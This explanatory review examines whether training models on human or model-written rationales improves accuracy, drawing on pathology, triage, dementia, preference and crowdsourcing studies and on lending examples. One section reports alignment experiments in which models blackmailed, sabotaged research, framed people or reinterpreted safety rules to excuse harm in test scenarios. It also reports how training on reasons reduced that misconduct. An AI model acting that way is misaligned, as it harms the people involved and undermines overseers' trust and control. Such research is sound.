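For the plain model, the highlights corrected about 66 of the 22,012 test reports, a gain that could be due to chance, while the additional reports corrected nearly 400. With the phrase layer, the highlights raised macro F1 significantly, and the additional reports did only slightly better, with overlapping intervals. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more documents if accuracy is the goal. Their results strongly support this advice for the plain model, but only weakly for the phrase-layer model, which performed better.

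The control also had two advantages. First, an additional report has more than forty times as many words as an average highlight, so matching the number of documents doesn't match the amount of text or the hours of work. Second, the original training reports came from cases where specialists had overruled the software, whereas most test reports were a random sample. The researchers also chose the additional reports at random, apart from matching the mix of cancer sites, so some of the benefit may have come from training on more typical reports. A lender whose highlights all come from overruled cases would have the same bias in its archive.

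The researchers also trained models on reports with the highlighted text deleted. On full test reports, the version with the phrase layer still got 90.0% right, the same as after training on complete reports. Training on the highlights alone gave only 78.0%. The reports therefore contain enough other clues for a model to learn the task without the passages that specialists considered decisive, which helps explain why the highlights added so little. Those clues could be valid evidence or spurious cues, and accuracy on similar reports doesn't show which.

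Metzner and colleagues also tried adding only 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancers. The results were erratic. The plain model's F1 for kidney cancer rose from 0.521 without highlights to 0.554 with 500, then fell to 0.432 with about 1,000. With the phrase layer, macro F1 over all sites fell slightly at every size. The researchers suggest that a few short snippets, which look nothing like full reports, may act as noise. They call the setup a low-resource scenario, but the models still had all 87,252 reports, so the experiment doesn't show what highlights do for an agency with only a few hundred decided cases.

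The highlights did slightly improve plausibility. On 2,446 test reports that had highlights, the researchers compared the words with the highest attention weights to the words specialists had highlighted. The match was closest after training on reports and highlights together. Training on additional reports produced about as close a match for one of the phrase layer's two sets of weights and a weaker match for the other. This agrees with the film-review result, but no person judged the explanations here, and researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a decision at all.

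### Random words and planted cues

A model can improve after training on highlights without learning anything from them. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained some models to attend to the words people had highlighted and others to attend to the same number of random words, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether a text is for or against something. The random words often helped about as much as the highlighted ones.

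The researchers think these gains arise because any extra target for attention adds noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could only memorise. Models with an attention target, human or random, were slower to start memorising. The gains in the main experiments were also largest when the training set was small, for example 100 texts, which is when memorising does the most harm. A lender with few past decisions might therefore see its model improve after adding officers' highlights and wrongly credit the officers' reasons.

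In a preliminary test by Metzner and colleagues, adding a layer that used the highlights to direct attention raised the plain model's macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.573. Adding the phrase layer without highlights raised it to 0.582. The first result alone could similarly have been mistaken for evidence that highlights help.

Training on human highlights made models less sensitive to strong spurious cues than training on random words did. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered 25%, 50% or 75% of a set of 500 film reviews, ending every sentence with an exclamation mark in positive reviews and a question mark in negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews with the punctuation reversed, so a model that relied on it would fail. Human highlights had the advantage even though the random words never included the planted punctuation.

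Of these experiments, this one is closest to the broker example, and it supports the argument that reasons help when labels don't settle which rule is valid. But at least a quarter of the training reviews had normal punctuation, so the labels alone provided some evidence against the cue, whereas the labels in the ambiguous loan archive would provide none.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a decision, and found that attention training did not shift these estimates in line with the attention weights. The models had learned to attend to the right words, but apparently did not base their decisions on them much more than before.

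### New topics

Spurious cues also cause errors on new kinds of cases. For example, a model that learns to spot arguments in texts about one set of topics may rely on the vocabulary of those topics and then do badly on others. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT's attention on highlights, using about 4,000 training sentences. This raised its F1 on new topics by 14% (95% interval 10% to 18%), from 0.69 to about 0.79, but by only 1% on familiar topics.

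That result would matter to an agency that trains a model on old types of claim and then receives a new type. But Kamp and colleagues ran the same test with three other models of similar size, and on new topics the highlights lowered the average F1 of all three, by 3% to 7%. So the benefit on new topics may be specific to BERT.

Across all 14 versions of the tasks and all four models, highlights raised average F1 over labels alone in 27 of 56 comparisons. The 95% interval excluded "no change" in about ten of those 27 and in six of the comparisons where F1 fell. These counts are rough because each interval rests on only three training runs.

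The largest gain was 22%, for ModernBERT on hate speech, with about 15,000 training texts. Highlights raised its F1 from 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without them. Highlights may have compensated for poor training that better settings might also have fixed.

The hate speech data had several annotators per text, so Kamp and colleagues could compare keeping every word that any annotator marked (the inclusive version) with keeping only the words that all of them marked (the strict version). They conclude that the inclusive version works better, because its relative gains were mostly larger. However, ModernBERT without highlights scored 0.50 in the inclusive comparison and 0.55 in the strict one, although the texts and labels were apparently the same. Training on highlights raised these scores to about 0.61 and 0.62. The inclusive version's apparent advantage therefore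 comes from its lower starting score, and the five-point gap between the starting scores is larger than most of the gains in the study.

Kamp and colleagues' conclusion that sufficiency doesn't predict these gains rests partly on correlations over only six datasets. The strongest correlation, for BERT, linked more sufficient highlights to larger gains, but it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.33). Metzner and colleagues removed the least sufficient highlights, which raised the plain model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586, but a stricter filter raised it only to 0.580. The model with the phrase layer did worse with the stricter filter than with no filter.

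### Larger and better models

Most of these models are small by current standards. The four that Kamp and colleagues used have between 110 million and 160 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) used highlights with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Its system, CHARM, detects which moral concerns a text expresses, such as fairness or loyalty. One part learns from human highlights in 3,245 social media posts and gives more weight to similar words in new texts. Other parts add scores from a dictionary of moral language and a signal for hate speech.

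Fu and Rizoiu measure performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random text with the moral concern above a random text without it. On news articles, CHARM scored 0.83 and an earlier model called Mformer scored 0.72, a gain of 15%. On Twitter posts, Mformer did slightly better, scoring 0.89 to CHARM's 0.87. On the highlighted posts, CHARM scored 0.79 and Mformer 0.61, which the paper reports as a gain of 29.5%. However, CHARM had trained on posts from that collection and Mformer had not, which gave CHARM an advantage.

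None of these figures isolates the effect of the highlights, because CHARM also has a much larger underlying model and the other added parts. Fu and Rizoiu identify the dictionary scores as the most important part for performance on new kinds of text. Without those scores, F1 on a set of debate arguments fell from 0.54 to 0.43. A fair test of the highlights would compare CHARM with an otherwise identical system trained without them.

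Some evidence suggests that highlights help less as models improve. Herrewijnen and colleagues saw clearer gains in BERT than in DeBERTa, a later model, and say that an earlier study found the same. One possible reason, suggested by the FEVER result, is that a model already scoring near the maximum has little left to gain. Another is that a model with better pretraining can already pick out the words that matter, so highlights add less, but none of these experiments tests that directly. Greater resistance to memorising doesn't seem to explain the difference, because DeBERTa began to memorise shuffled labels sooner than BERT did.

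Other results suggest instead that stronger models gain more from highlights. In the pathology experiment, highlights raised macro F1 by 0.020 for the better model and 0.004 for the plain one. In Kamp and colleagues' study, ModernBERT, which is much newer than BERT, had the largest gain, though from a low starting score. The models in these comparisons also differ in design as well as strength. To learn whether a lender with a large modern model should still collect highlights, researchers would need to train several sizes of the same model on the same cases, with human highlights, random highlights and none.

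## Experiments with written rationales

A written rationale can include information that a highlight leaves out, such as the lender's 43% limit. People usually wrote the rationales in early experiments, but in most recent ones a language model is given a case and its correct answer, and writes a reason for that answer. A model asked why a lender refused a loan will give a reason that would justify the refusal, whether or not it was the loan officer's reason. Results from model-written rationales therefore apply only partly to officers' notes.

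Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, the best-known collection of human-written explanations, in 2018. Crowd workers explained the label for each pair of sentences in a sentence or so, and the researchers trained models to produce explanations along with their answers. The collection made this kind of training a standard research topic but did not settle whether explanations improve the answers. Hase and Bansal later found no significant gain from explanations on three existing datasets, the largest of which was e-SNLI.

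In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on a model's final answers to mathematics problems with feedback on each step of its working. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but feedback on answers alone tended to leave more faulty working behind the correct ones. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that on harder problems, feedback on each step was clearly better for picking out correct solutions. People in both projects marked steps that a model had written instead of writing reasons themselves, which is quicker. People can also agree more easily on whether a step in algebra is valid than on whether an applicant's debts are "too high".

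Since then, language models have largely taken over writing the rationales from people. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, attribute the change to the high cost of human labour and the models' growing ability.

### Nurses' reasons in telephone triage

Hasan and colleagues trained models on both nurses' reasons and model-written ones, which allows the most direct comparison of the two. Each model predicts which of 12 recommendations a nurse made on a call, from home care to going to the emergency department immediately, then explains its prediction. The label is a judgment by a trained person applying guidelines, which makes this task more like adjudication than most.

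The researchers prepared three versions of the reasons. The first consists of the nurses' own terse notes. One records an earache with pain that is moderate, or severe and inadequately treated, followed by "yes". It reads like a line ticked in a protocol, so it resembles a reason code more than an explanation written for the call. For the second version, a language model rewrote these notes as grammatical sentences of fewer than 20 words, with instructions to add nothing. For the third, the researchers gave a model the call note and the recommendation and had it write its own reason. Its reason for the earache adds a medical purpose, to "prevent complications", that the nurse didn't mention.

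Hasan and colleagues compared the three versions using their smallest model, which has 77 million parameters, and 12% of the data. Training on the recommendations alone gave a macro F1 of 48.8 out of 100. The table shows the effect of adding reasons, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets. The older method, Distilling Step-by-Step, also trains a model to predict labels and write reasons, but without Reason2Decide's preliminary stage or its gradual switch to the model's own predictions.

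| Training method | Nurses' own reasons | Nurses' reasons, reworded by a model | Model-written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling Step-by-Step | 48.0 (0.4) | 47.5 (2.1) | 49.7 (0.6) |
| Reason2Decide | 50.8 (1.0) | 51.1 (0.4) | 50.1 (0.1) |

Every version of Reason2Decide beat training on labels alone, by 1.3 to 2.4 points, and the differences between versions were about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers conclude that model-written reasons can substitute for costly human ones. However, the first stage of Reason2Decide, which trains the model only to write reasons, used model-written reasons in every version. The score of 50.8 for nurses' reasons therefore comes from training on both nurse-written and model-written reasons.

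The older method has no such stage, so its first column is the only result for human reasons alone. That result is 0.8 points below the one for training on labels. Three runs are too few to show that the nurses' reasons lowered the score, but they give no sign of a benefit either.

Hasan and colleagues used only model-written reasons on the full data of about 171,000 training calls. Reason2Decide beat training on labels alone by 3.2 points for the smallest model, 2.8 for the middle one and 3.7 for the largest. The last figure is unreliable because the label-only scores for the largest model had a standard deviation of 7.2 points.

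Most of the gain seems to depend on how the training combines reasons with decisions. The middle model scored 57.1 when trained on labels alone and 59.9 with the whole method. It scored 57.3 without the gradual switch to its own predictions, and 58.3 without the preliminary stage. An agency that only added its staff's notes to the training data might therefore see very little improvement.

Some of the remaining gain could come from the additional training itself. In the highlight experiments, random words often helped about as much as the words people had chosen. The triage study did not include a comparable test with reasons shuffled between calls.

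The researchers also tried two sets of biomedical questions. On PubMedQA, which uses the conclusions of research abstracts as reasons, the method raised scores by 2.8, 0.8 and 0.7 points for the three model sizes. The other set has only 82 test questions, too few to distinguish gains of this size from chance.

### Reasons that made predictions worse

A much larger comparison gave the opposite result. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict whether a person would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. They used the health records of 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 later received such a diagnosis. The records are sparse, with about 18 of 1,167 possible entries per person.

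A language model wrote all the reasons, given each person's record and whether the diagnosis followed, and explained why the record pointed to that result. The researchers then trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, either to give only the prediction or to write the reasons before predicting. They varied the form of the reasons, the amount of data, the learning rate and how the models picked their words, for 504 combinations in total.

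Training on reasons lowered the average AUC from 0.734 with labels only to 0.604 with reasons in free prose and 0.592 with reasons in numbered steps, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best model that wrote reasons first reached 0.698, below the label-only median of 0.755. Increasing the training data from about 1,500 examples to 15,300 widened the gap, raising the label-only average by 0.065 but the free-prose average by only 0.030. Su and colleagues report extremely small p-values for these differences. The 504 results are not independent, because all the models took the same test of 853 people, but a gap of 0.13 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

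The test group for the two best models included 189 people who later had the diagnosis and 664 who did not. The label-only model found 91 of the 189 and raised 26 false alarms. The model that wrote free-prose reasons found 77 and raised 86 false alarms, often because it treated high body weight, smoking or weak cognitive scores as enough to predict the diagnosis. It also missed people whose records had no explicit dementia code, even when those records showed warning signs such as diabetes and depression.

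A clinical expert rated a sample of the reasons to check whether their quality was the problem. The average scores, apparently out of ten, ranged from 7.0 to 8.7 for logic, medical correctness, relevance and fidelity to the record. These ratings measure whether a reason is true and plausible, but not whether it separates future patients from everyone else. High blood pressure, for example, may be a correct part of one person's explanation and also be present in many people who stay well. A lender would have the same problem with notes written after a default. "High debts and a short time in the job" may be accurate, but it will also describe many borrowers who repaid.

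As a second check, Su and colleagues put five worked examples, each with a record, a reason and a prediction, in the prompt of an untrained model. This raised the average AUC from 0.552 to 0.648, while reasoning step by step without examples gave 0.563. The researchers take the improvement as evidence that the reasons contain useful information. But neither baseline had any examples, so five records with predictions and no reasons might have helped as much. Even with the examples, the untrained models did worse than the average model trained on labels.

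The most informative experiment changed only the order. Using the same free-prose reasons, the researchers trained the models to give the prediction first and the reasons afterwards:

| AUC | Prediction only | Reasons, then prediction | Prediction, then reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

The loss disappeared, and both models did slightly better than with labels alone. The test included only 853 people, so that advantage may be due to chance.

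Su and colleagues attribute this to the reasons containing the answer. Each reason was written with knowledge of whether the person would get the diagnosis, and one sample ends by stating that progression to it "is therefore supported". In training, the model only has to copy the answer from the end of the reason. For a new person, it has to write the reason without being given the answer, and its prediction then follows whatever it wrote. Predicting first avoids this problem because the model has to learn to predict from the record itself.

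A smaller experiment on cardiovascular disease had a similar result, with an AUC of 0.669 for labels alone and 0.632 for reasons first. The experiment used one model and one training run, and the researchers did not test the order again.

### Why triage and disease prediction disagree

The triage and dementia studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Hasan and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
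| Label | A nurse's recommendation | A diagnosis within five years |
| Author of the reasons | Nurses, or a model that saw the recommendation | A model that saw the later result |
| Order | Recommendation, then reasons | Reasons, then prediction, in the main experiment |
| Size of trained model | 77 million to 800 million parameters | 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Test | Macro F1 on about 9,700 calls | AUC on 853 people |

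Who wrote the reasons probably doesn't explain the different results. In both the full triage experiment and the dementia experiment, a model that had seen the answer wrote the reasons, yet the triage experiment still produced gains. The choice of measure doesn't seem to matter much either, since precision and the other scores that Su and colleagues report for their best models also fell when the reasons came first.

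The order of rationale and decision is the best-supported explanation, because the dementia models recovered when only the order changed. Hasan and colleagues' model always predicts before it explains, so it avoids this problem. On this explanation, the two studies largely agree that rationales do no harm and may help a little when they follow the decision, but can do serious damage if they come first and were written by someone who knew the answer.

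The type of label could still contribute. A nurse's reason lists the criteria the nurse applied, most of which are in the call note, so a model has a fair chance of writing the right reason and reaching the right recommendation from it. No entry in a health record determines who will develop dementia, so a model that has to explain first bases its prediction on a guess. Training a triage model to write its reasons first would test this, but Hasan and colleagues did not do so. If that model did nearly as well as one that did not write its reasons first, the type of label would matter more than the dementia results suggest.

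Loan officers usually write their notes after deciding, so a lender that trains a model to write the note before the decision takes the same risk. Training the model to decide first is safer, but the reasons it then gives the applicant cannot have affected the decision. Any benefit has to come from what the model learned during training.

### Telling good reasons from bad ones

Just and colleagues studied a different kind of decision, which of two answers to a question is better. Developers use such preferences to train language models, typically by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Just and colleagues asked a language model to explain each preference and added the explanation to the loss:

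loss = preference loss + γ × (−log p(r | x, y₁ ≻ y₂))

Here x is the question, y₁ ≻ y₂ means that answer y₁ is preferred to y₂, r is the reason, and γ is the weight on the reasons. The reason again comes after the decision it explains.

When trained on preferences without reasons, the model needed about 9,000 of them before its answers beat the starting model's 60% of the time. With reasons, it needed about 3,000 and eventually won more than 66% of the time. In most of these experiments, the model being trained, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote the reasons itself, so the improvement didn't come from a more knowledgeable model. Reasons from two other small models worked about as well.

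The reasons also seem to have reduced the model's reliance on a spurious cue, the length of an answer. In one of the two datasets, preferred answers averaged 1,305 characters and the others 1,124. The model trained on preferences alone got worse with more of this data, which the researchers attribute partly to its learning to write longer answers. Adding reasons shortened its answers by 37%.

Just and colleagues also tested bad reasons. When they shuffled the reasons so that each belonged to a different pair of answers, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the proper reasons. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons, the model won 10%. This differs sharply from the highlight experiments, where random words often did no harm, and it means that the benefit of written reasons doesn't come merely from the extra text. But both comparisons were with a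 model trained on proper reasons, so they don't show how much worse bad reasons are than none.

GPT-4o, another language model, judged all these contests, and it may favour the clear and concise style that the reasons often praised. The improvement was also in the model's writing. The contests didn't measure whether it got better at deciding which of two new answers people would prefer, a task closer to deciding claims.

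A rationale can be poor even when the decision is right. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) addresses this problem in misinformation detection. The researchers had several language models write rationales, then trained one model on all those that led to the correct label and another on a smaller selection that had passed further checks. The second model did significantly better, although the first was trained on nearly three times as many rationales. Models trained only on a sentence stating the label did poorly, so rationales clearly helped here, unlike in the dementia study.

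Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, use the difference between good and bad reasons directly as a training signal. Their system, DECERT, trains a model to compare two answers, write its reasons and give a verdict. The correct verdicts come from people, but the training uses no human reasons. For each comparison, two language models draft eight judgments, and an automated procedure scores each draft's reasons from 0 to 1 in three respects. Soundness is whether the claims are true and follow from one another, coverage is whether the draft deals with the important differences between the answers, and decision support is whether its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. The overall quality is

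Q = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

Multiplying the scores prevents a draft from making up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. For example, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, Q is about 0.42, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6.

A draft with the right verdict always ranks above one with the wrong verdict, however good the reasons in the wrong one. When all eight verdicts are right, labels can't distinguish the drafts, so the system trains the model to prefer the draft with the highest Q to the one with the lowest, provided the two scores are far enough apart. In a lending version, two drafts might both have the verdict "refuse" for an applicant at 48% of income, one because 48% exceeds 43% and the other because the application came through a broker. The lender's policy has no criterion for brokers, so the second draft would score zero for decision support and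 zero overall. Training would then make the model less likely to cite brokers as a reason, even though both decisions were correct.

Sun and colleagues measured how often a model picked the better of two answers regardless of which it saw first. Models often rely on the order of the answers, which is a spurious cue. Adding about 3,000 pairs of correct drafts to the training data raised the score from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. Some of the gain may come from the larger amount of training data.

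The reasons improved as well. The share of conclusions that didn't follow from the stated evidence fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. When the researchers changed an important fact in an answer, the share of reasons that changed to match rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for one of the two models they trained. The reasons also came closer to checklists written by people, which the training never used. Sun and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that the written reasons determined the verdict.

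This method is attractive to an agency because its staff would not have to write reasons, though they would still have to set out the criteria and check that the automated scores make sense. The scores depend on language models, which may miss the same problems as the models that wrote the drafts.

### Teaching a model why it should behave well

Two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are among the clearest tests of training on reasons against training on correct actions alone, though they examine a model's conduct rather than how it decides cases.

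In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 model-written responses to similar scenarios, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well, and misconduct fell to 15%. A second version used the same training scenarios and again kept only good behaviour, but the responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation openly. After this training, misconduct was about 3%.

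The final actions in the two training sets were equally good, so the deliberation is the most likely cause of the difference, though not the only possible one. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, says the second set of responses was rewritten to include deliberation, which would have left the rest of each response mostly unchanged. According to the full post, however, the researchers generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to be transparent and to defer to people on important decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The two sets could therefore also differ in tone or in how cautious the model was. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, because some of the comparisons gave similar figures when every set had exactly 8,000 responses.

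Both sets closely resembled the test. In a further experiment, the model trained on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical problem. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, reducing misconduct to about 1%. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. A model revised each response to fit Anthropic's written principles as the last step in preparing the conversations. Without that step, misconduct was 19%.

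*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for general rules rather than for individual examples. The researchers wrote a document setting out how a model should behave and why. They used a language model to produce many texts discussing the document, then trained the target model on those texts before training it on any examples of good behaviour.

Their simplest experiment closely matches the ambiguous loan archive. Two copies of a model were trained on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on texts that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on texts that explained them by a liking for American things. The examples fit both explanations, so the texts determined which principle each copy learned. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport,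 while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

Li and colleagues then tested misconduct in scenarios much like those that Kutasov and colleagues used:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with step-by-step reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory texts, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The explanatory texts added 41 million training tokens, so the last two rows don't compare equal amounts of training. The advantage also shrank with more examples. Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct when trained on up to 80,000 examples with reasoning and no explanatory texts.

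The researchers also compared a document that explained its rules with one of equal length that broke the same rules down into detailed subrules. Both led to less misconduct than the bare rules. Explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to excuse something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

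An agency might get something similar by training a model on its policy manual and commentary, without notes on individual files. The evidence for this is indirect because the scenarios tempt a model to do something plainly wrong, whereas most claims depend on disputed facts or on how a rule applies. Anthropic's staff and research fellows also designed the scenarios and the training, and models wrote nearly all the text.

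### People's reasons and models' reasons

Hasan and colleagues' triage comparison is the only experiment here that trains on both human and model-written reasons for the same decisions. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) also compares the two, but uses them in the instructions for models that classify relationships between concepts. Human reasons raised one model's F1 by 18% and lowered another's by 24%. Model-written reasons gave larger and steadier gains. For example, one model gained 34% from them and 15% from human reasons. But the model-written reasons followed a fixed scheme, which included stating what would change the answer. People given the same scheme might have written more useful reasons.

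Consistency is probably the main advantage of model-written reasons. A model explains every case in the same style, while a tired person may write only "declined, does not meet criteria." It can also add general knowledge that a small model may lack, such as the complications of an untreated earache. When a larger model writes the reasons, part of any gain may therefore come from its knowledge of the subject and have little to do with how the original decision-maker reasoned.

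A model asked to explain a refusal has to guess at the lender's own rules if they aren't in the file. Without the lender's 43% limit, for example, it may give a sensible reason based on a limit the lender doesn't use. The officer knows the limit, along with any special schemes and exceptions. Model-written reasons will also tend to hide improper grounds. If the officer refused a creditworthy applicant because of a surname, the model will tend to cite something acceptable from the file instead, which adds a plausible reason for an unjustified refusal to the training data.

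The nurses' notes don't test this advantage of human reasons very well, because they mostly repeat criteria from a protocol. The trained models reproduced the notes' wording much more closely than the wording of the model-written reasons. None of these studies trains on reasons containing information that no model could work out from the file, such as an arbitrator's long award or an officer's account of why an exception was justified.

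### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares labels with human reasons on real adjudication while holding annotator time equal. Hasan and colleagues come closest, but they gave the label-only model the same calls as the others and did not count the nurses' time. If an officer takes three times as long to make a decision with written reasons as to make one without, a model trained on 3,000 explained files should be compared with one trained on 9,000 unexplained files. In Metzner and colleagues' pathology experiment, additional reports improved the plain model far more than highlights did, which suggests that the extra files can matter a lot.

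A lender or benefits agency could run the comparison on its own cases. It would split a fixed number of staff hours between two groups. One group would decide as many files as possible, and the other would decide fewer files and explain each decision. The agency would train one model on each group's work. It would train a third model on the second group's decisions with model-written reasons, and a fourth on the same decisions with the officers' reasons shuffled between files, to separate the effect of the reasons from that of additional text. Each model that learns from reasons would need two versions, one that decides first and one that explains first.

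The test should include ordinary new files and files in which a known spurious cue conflicts with the valid reasons, such as those of broker clients with low debts. Officers who must write reasons may decide differently from those who don't, so a panel that took no part in the training should determine the correct answers for the test files.

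## What rationales cost to collect

If a loan officer takes 4 minutes to decide a file and 3 more to write the reason, 7,000 minutes of work will produce either 1,750 plain decisions or 1,000 decisions with reasons. Each explained file therefore has to teach a model as much as 1.75 plain ones. In general, if a label takes t minutes and its rationale takes r more, the break-even rate is

(t + r) / t = 1 + r/t

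Rationales are easier to justify for cases that take a long time to decide, because writing the reasons adds proportionally less work. An officer who spends two hours reading a disability claim and ten minutes writing the reasons has a break-even rate of 1.08. For an officer who decides each card application in 20 seconds and needs a minute to explain it, the rate is 4.

The rule applies when an agency pays people to decide cases for training, for example because its scheme is new and it has no archive of past decisions. An established lender gets its labels free, since its officers have to decide every application anyway. For that lender, spending 3 minutes writing a rationale for each of 10,000 files adds 500 hours of work, and the gain in accuracy has to justify that time.

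### Measuring the exchange rate

The break-even rate has to be compared with the exchange rate, the number of plain cases that one explained case is worth. To measure the exchange rate, a developer trains models on increasing numbers of plain cases, plots their accuracy, and does the same with explained cases. If 1,000 explained cases give 85% accuracy and the plain curve reaches 85% at 2,200 cases, the exchange rate is 2.2. That is above the break-even rate of 1.75, so the reasons are worth collecting. The developer can reach the same answer by plotting both curves against staff hours and seeing which is higher at the lender's budget. The exchange rate can change as the data grows, so the lender should measure it near the number of cases it expects to use.

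Many experiments compare equal numbers of cases, which ignores the time people spend giving reasons. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) shows how much this distorts the comparison. It timed four people working on film reviews, two of its authors in a pilot and two paid students in a more controlled study. Each person labelled 50 reviews as positive or negative, labelled another 50 and highlighted the reasons in the text, and highlighted reasons in a further 50 that were already labelled. The table gives seconds per kilobyte of text, and a review is about four kilobytes.

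| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Highlights, label known | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15 | 24 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Student 2 | 7 | 30 | 32 | 4.5 |
| Author 1 | 9 | 17 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Author 2 | 25 | 61 | 38 | 2.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for everyone except student 2. That student's time rose by a larger factor, largely because their labelling was very fast, at about 28 seconds a review. Highlighting would probably also add proportionally more time for an officer who normally skims files.

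One of the researchers made the highlights for the training experiments. With 800 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 86.9% to 89.3%, a gain of 2.4 points. But if highlighting doubles the time per review, the fair comparison is with 1,600 plain reviews, which gave 88.5%. The advantage then falls to 0.8 points, or fewer than two of the 200 test reviews, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. In this experiment, a highlighted review was therefore probably worth a little more than two plain ones. At student 2's speed, 800 highlighted reviews would take as long as 3,600 plain ones, which is more reviews than the whole collection contains.

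Highlighting passages in only half of the 800 reviews gave 89.2% accuracy, almost the full benefit, and took as much work as 1,200 plain labels. A lender may therefore not need reasons for every file. Zaidan and colleagues also suspect that a "lazy" annotator would contribute more per hour than a thorough one, because the most noticeable passages are quick to mark and may be the most useful.

The timings also support recording reasons during the decision. For three of the four annotators, highlighting reasons in an already labelled review took about one and a half times as long as labelling a review, presumably because they still had to read it. Metzner and colleagues agree with an earlier paper that collecting the label and the rationale together gives the most benefit for the effort, though their own experiment did not test this.

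### When asking for reasons improves the labels

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, found that rationales added much less time when anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers gave only a judgment. In the other, they also pasted in two or three supporting sentences from the page. The researchers collected 3,500 judgments with each version, five per page for 700 pages, and paid 5 cents per judgment. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 27 seconds without an excerpt and 29 seconds with one, a break-even rate of 1.07.

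These experienced workers were about 8% of the total but made about half of the judgments. When they had to supply an excerpt, even they started more slowly and sped up more gradually. The researchers think both versions eventually require the same reading and thought, and that the excerpt just makes the thinking explicit. Pasting a sentence is easier than writing one, so officers who have to write a note may never get the extra time down to two seconds.

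Asking for excerpts affected the labels more than the time taken. A single worker agreed with trained assessors 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. Combining five judgments per page raised agreement to 86% without excerpts and 92% with them. Three judgments with excerpts came close to 90%. At the experienced workers' speed, those three would take 87 seconds, compared with 135 seconds for five judgments without excerpts. Asking for reasons can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody trains a model on them.

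Part of this improvement may come from who did the work. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, notes that both versions of the task paid the same. Workers who expected the excerpts to take longer may have avoided the task, abandoned it or rushed it. If careless workers were the most likely to stay away, accuracy would have risen even if writing reasons improved nobody's judgment. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) used the same design to collect about 25,000 judgments for *Crowd vs. Expert*, so it is at least practical on a larger scale. Trained officers who answer for their decisions presumably start well above 65% accuracy, so they have less room to improve.

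### Turning reasons into labelling rules

Reasons replace the most labels when each one is used to label other cases. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that does this. Someone might explain that two people in a news report are married "because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". A program translates this explanation into a rule and discards the rule if it mislabels the example it came from or gives every example the same label. The remaining rules label thousands of new examples, a statistical model gives less weight to rules that often conflict with the others, and a classifier trains on the results.

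The researchers compared 30 explained examples with various numbers of plain ones:

| Task | F1, 30 explained | F1, 30 plain | Plain examples needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in the news | 50.1 | 15.5 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.1 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Protein interactions | 47.3 | 39.3 | 150 to 300 |

Hancock and colleagues describe this as training a classifier 5 to 100 times faster, but the table's figures are numbers of examples, not minutes. The time saved is smaller because an explained example takes longer to collect than a labeled one. Even if it took three times as long, explanations would still save time at the lowest ratio in the table, where one explained example replaces about 5 labeled ones.

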